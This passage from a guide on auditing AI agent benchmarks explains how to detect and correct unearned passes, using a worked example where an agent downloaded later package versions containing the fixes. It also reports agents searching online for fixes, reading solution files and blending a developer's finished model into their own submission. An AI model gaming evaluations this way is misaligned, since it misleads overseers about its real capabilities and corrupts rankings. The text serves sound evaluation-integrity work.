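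3. **Read a random sample of passes.** Two reviewers read 60 of the 194 traces and judge 21 passes, or 35%, unearned. They also read the seven suspicious passes on faulty tasks, but only to look for a cause. Adding them to the sample would push the estimate up.
4. **Find the channel.** In all 21 cases the agent had used the package installer to download a later version of the project, which contained the fix. The installer command is the route. The channel is any access to later versions of the code.
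5. **Repair the channel.** The evaluators replace the live package server with a copy from before each fix. They then rerun the null agent and the reference solution to make sure that the repair has not broken anything.
6. **Replay the old traces.** The 21 exploits now fail, and the 39 honest solutions still pass.
7. **Run fresh attempts.** The model attempts all 200 tasks again and passes 151, including one of the faulty ones. Reviewers read another 60 passes and find none unearned.

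The sample in step 3 needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval, which Luo and colleagues also use for their violation rates, behaves better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when a share is near zero. For an observed share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.35 and n = 60, the range is 24% to 48%. For all 194 passes, that is 47 to 92 unearned passes, with a best estimate of 68. Subtracting 68 would leave 126 earned passes and a score of 63%.

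In step 6, an old trace can fail on replay for reasons unrelated to the repair. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark set in a simulated world of apps. Controlling execution conditions changed the number of replays that met a strict standard by 26, but by only four when the comparison was limited to the final database and the grader's result. The evaluators should therefore replay the exploits on the old harness first. If an exploit fails there too, its failure on the new harness isn't evidence that the repair worked.

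Replay also tests only the old route. An agent may find another way to the same information, as happened with the second copy of a hidden test in SWE-Bench Pro, so the fresh attempts are necessary. They should cover all 200 tasks, because a model with some luck in its first run will lose some passes on any second run, and rerunning only the tasks it passed could only lower its score. If nobody legitimately passes a task after it is repaired, Luo and colleagues report it as sealed but not yet fit for reuse.

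The model scored 75.5% on the repaired version, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. The earlier 97% was false because the package server leaked the fixes. The new score is higher than 63% because the model could solve some of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. None of the 60 passes checked was unearned, but up to 6% of all 151 passes, or about nine, still could be. The predecessor's 71% and the leader's 88% came from the leaky version, so the evaluators have to rerun those models before ranking them against the new one.

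Even if the reviewers had found no unearned passes in step 3, the traces would not have shown that the score was valid. A model that learned the fixes in training can write them without opening a file or visiting a website. In that case, the model's passes on seven of the eight faulty tasks would be the main evidence of a leak, and the evaluators would need new tasks to test for one.

### The score of a flagged run

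The rule for scoring unearned passes can greatly change the result. Suppose the evaluators in the example had read every trace and found 68 unearned passes. Setting them to zero gives 126 out of 200, or 63%. Dropping them from the calculation gives 126 out of 132, or 95%, which is almost the original false score. Dropping them barely lowers the score because the audit removes only passes, so the remaining tasks are mostly ones the model solved.

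*OWE-Bench* gives a run zero if a deliberate exploit reached the work that the grader scored. The released audit data includes the original scores of those runs, so readers can undo the decision. PostTrainBench, where agents train a small language model, instead gives a flagged run the untrained model's score. That makes sense when the starting point already earns points, because a zero would mean that the agent had made the model useless.

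Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, also study agents that train models, but each agent makes many submissions and only the best accepted one counts. They exclude any submission that cheated, so it can't supply the final model, but keep it in the denominator of the cheating rate. One agent lost a submission because it had mixed the developer's finished model into its own at 20%, but it could still score with an honest one. This rule suits a search over many attempts. On a benchmark that averages all attempts, keeping the excluded run in the denominator would be the same as giving it zero.

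A third option is to flag the run but keep its score when the verdict did not depend on the shortcut. That seems fair if the agent tried to open a protected file, failed, and then did the work. It is harder to apply if the agent saw the answer, because code that differs from the real fix may still borrow its main idea. Evaluators should keep the score only if the trace shows that the attempt was blocked or that the useful work came first. Otherwise, they should repeat the run.

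### The cost of checking

If reading a trace takes 20 minutes, two reviewers who both read the same 60 traces need 40 hours in total. A judging model can help them decide where to start. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, gives each of 1,300 attempts a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Honest work scores near 0, the first suspicious action, such as reading a solution file, scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores 0.85 or more. Reviewers can read the highest-scoring attempts first, but they still need to read a random sample of the low-scoring ones to find out what the judge misses.

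The cost of running new attempts varies widely. Wan and colleagues ran all 467 of their tasks five times for between $8 and $730 per model. On *OWE-Bench*, one attempt by Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $105, so its 208 attempts cost nearly $22,000, not counting the graphics processors. A small group can't routinely repeat an evaluation that expensive, but it can rerun the null agent and the reference solution and ask the developer to pay for the rest.

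### False accusations and disclosure

A false score can come from a broken harness, so the first public statement should describe the fault and leave out motives. In Du and colleagues' audits, reviewers first record what happened: the agent carried out the action, the system blocked it, a complete search found nothing, a partial search found nothing, or the outcome is unknown. They then decide whether the action broke a rule, quoting the rule that applied when the run began or writing that there was none. A later rule can't turn an old run into a violation, but reviewers may still report that the action made the score invalid.

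Under Hamin and Edelman's rubric, a partial search that finds nothing does not count as a clean result. The web searches that Dreadnode counted as cheating in its runs without an instruction would make the score invalid but would not be a violation. To prevent such disputes, Hamin and Edelman recommend putting clear rules in the task and agreeing, for each benchmark, on the tools and permissions an agent may have.

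A second opinion should come from a different model family or, better, from a person. Wu and colleagues had one model judge each turn of a conversation and another review the verdict. The reviewers rewrote 40.9% of the verdicts overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% of those it saw and Claude Opus 5 only 25.4%. The verdicts were about software work, not cheating, but the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of reviewer. Reviewers can also work without knowing whether the run passed. Cursor did this in an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, which Luo and colleagues cite. It found that the agent had looked up the fix online in 57% of attempts and searched the project's history in 9%.

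Publishing auditors' decisions lets others test how reliably cheating is detected. PostTrainBench has released its auditors' rulings on 90 of its 91 runs. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) used them to test an automated judge, which flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had found cheating. It missed one because the script that prepared the training data was not in the saved record. Evaluators who want reliable verdicts therefore need to save files such as this script along with the agent's messages.

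Future models may train on any evaluation material that is released. Wan and colleagues, who published their answer keys and 44,362 transcripts, acknowledge this risk and plan to use a private set of tasks for later rankings. A notice about a flagged result can be much shorter than such a release. It should give the old and new scores, the harness versions, the number of traces read, the cause, and the other entries that the fault may have affected.

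### Auditing the leaderboard's owner

The owner of a leaderboard usually controls the harness, the traces and the decision to investigate, and may also have a stake in the ranking. Du and colleagues wrote the rubric for cheating, applied it to their own system and its rivals, and reported a cheating rate of 0.0% for their own. Human reviewers rechecked every case of cheating that the auditing model identified, but this can't find cases the model missed, and Du and colleagues have not yet published how often the reviewers and the model agreed. The zero may be correct, since their system restricts what its agents can do, but an outside audit would make it easier to believe.

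A conflict of interest can also come from the models used to build a benchmark. One company's models wrote all the tasks for Wan and colleagues' benchmark, tested whether they were solvable and repaired those that failed. The same company's models appear in the ranking. A program determines which models pass, and the top model on the longest chains came from a different company. Wan and colleagues still acknowledge that the tasks may favour the model family that wrote them, because they did not repeat the process with another family.

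If the benchmark is public, outsiders can do part of the audit without permission. Wan and colleagues released scripts that confirm the tasks are unchanged and replay the reference solutions, and these need no network connection or paid model. For the rest of the audit, the owner has to give an auditor the traces, container images and scoring logs. The auditor should choose which runs to read, draw the random sample and publish the findings without the owner's approval. When the owner also develops one of the ranked models, that model's entry should be audited this way before its score appears, whether or not it looks suspicious.
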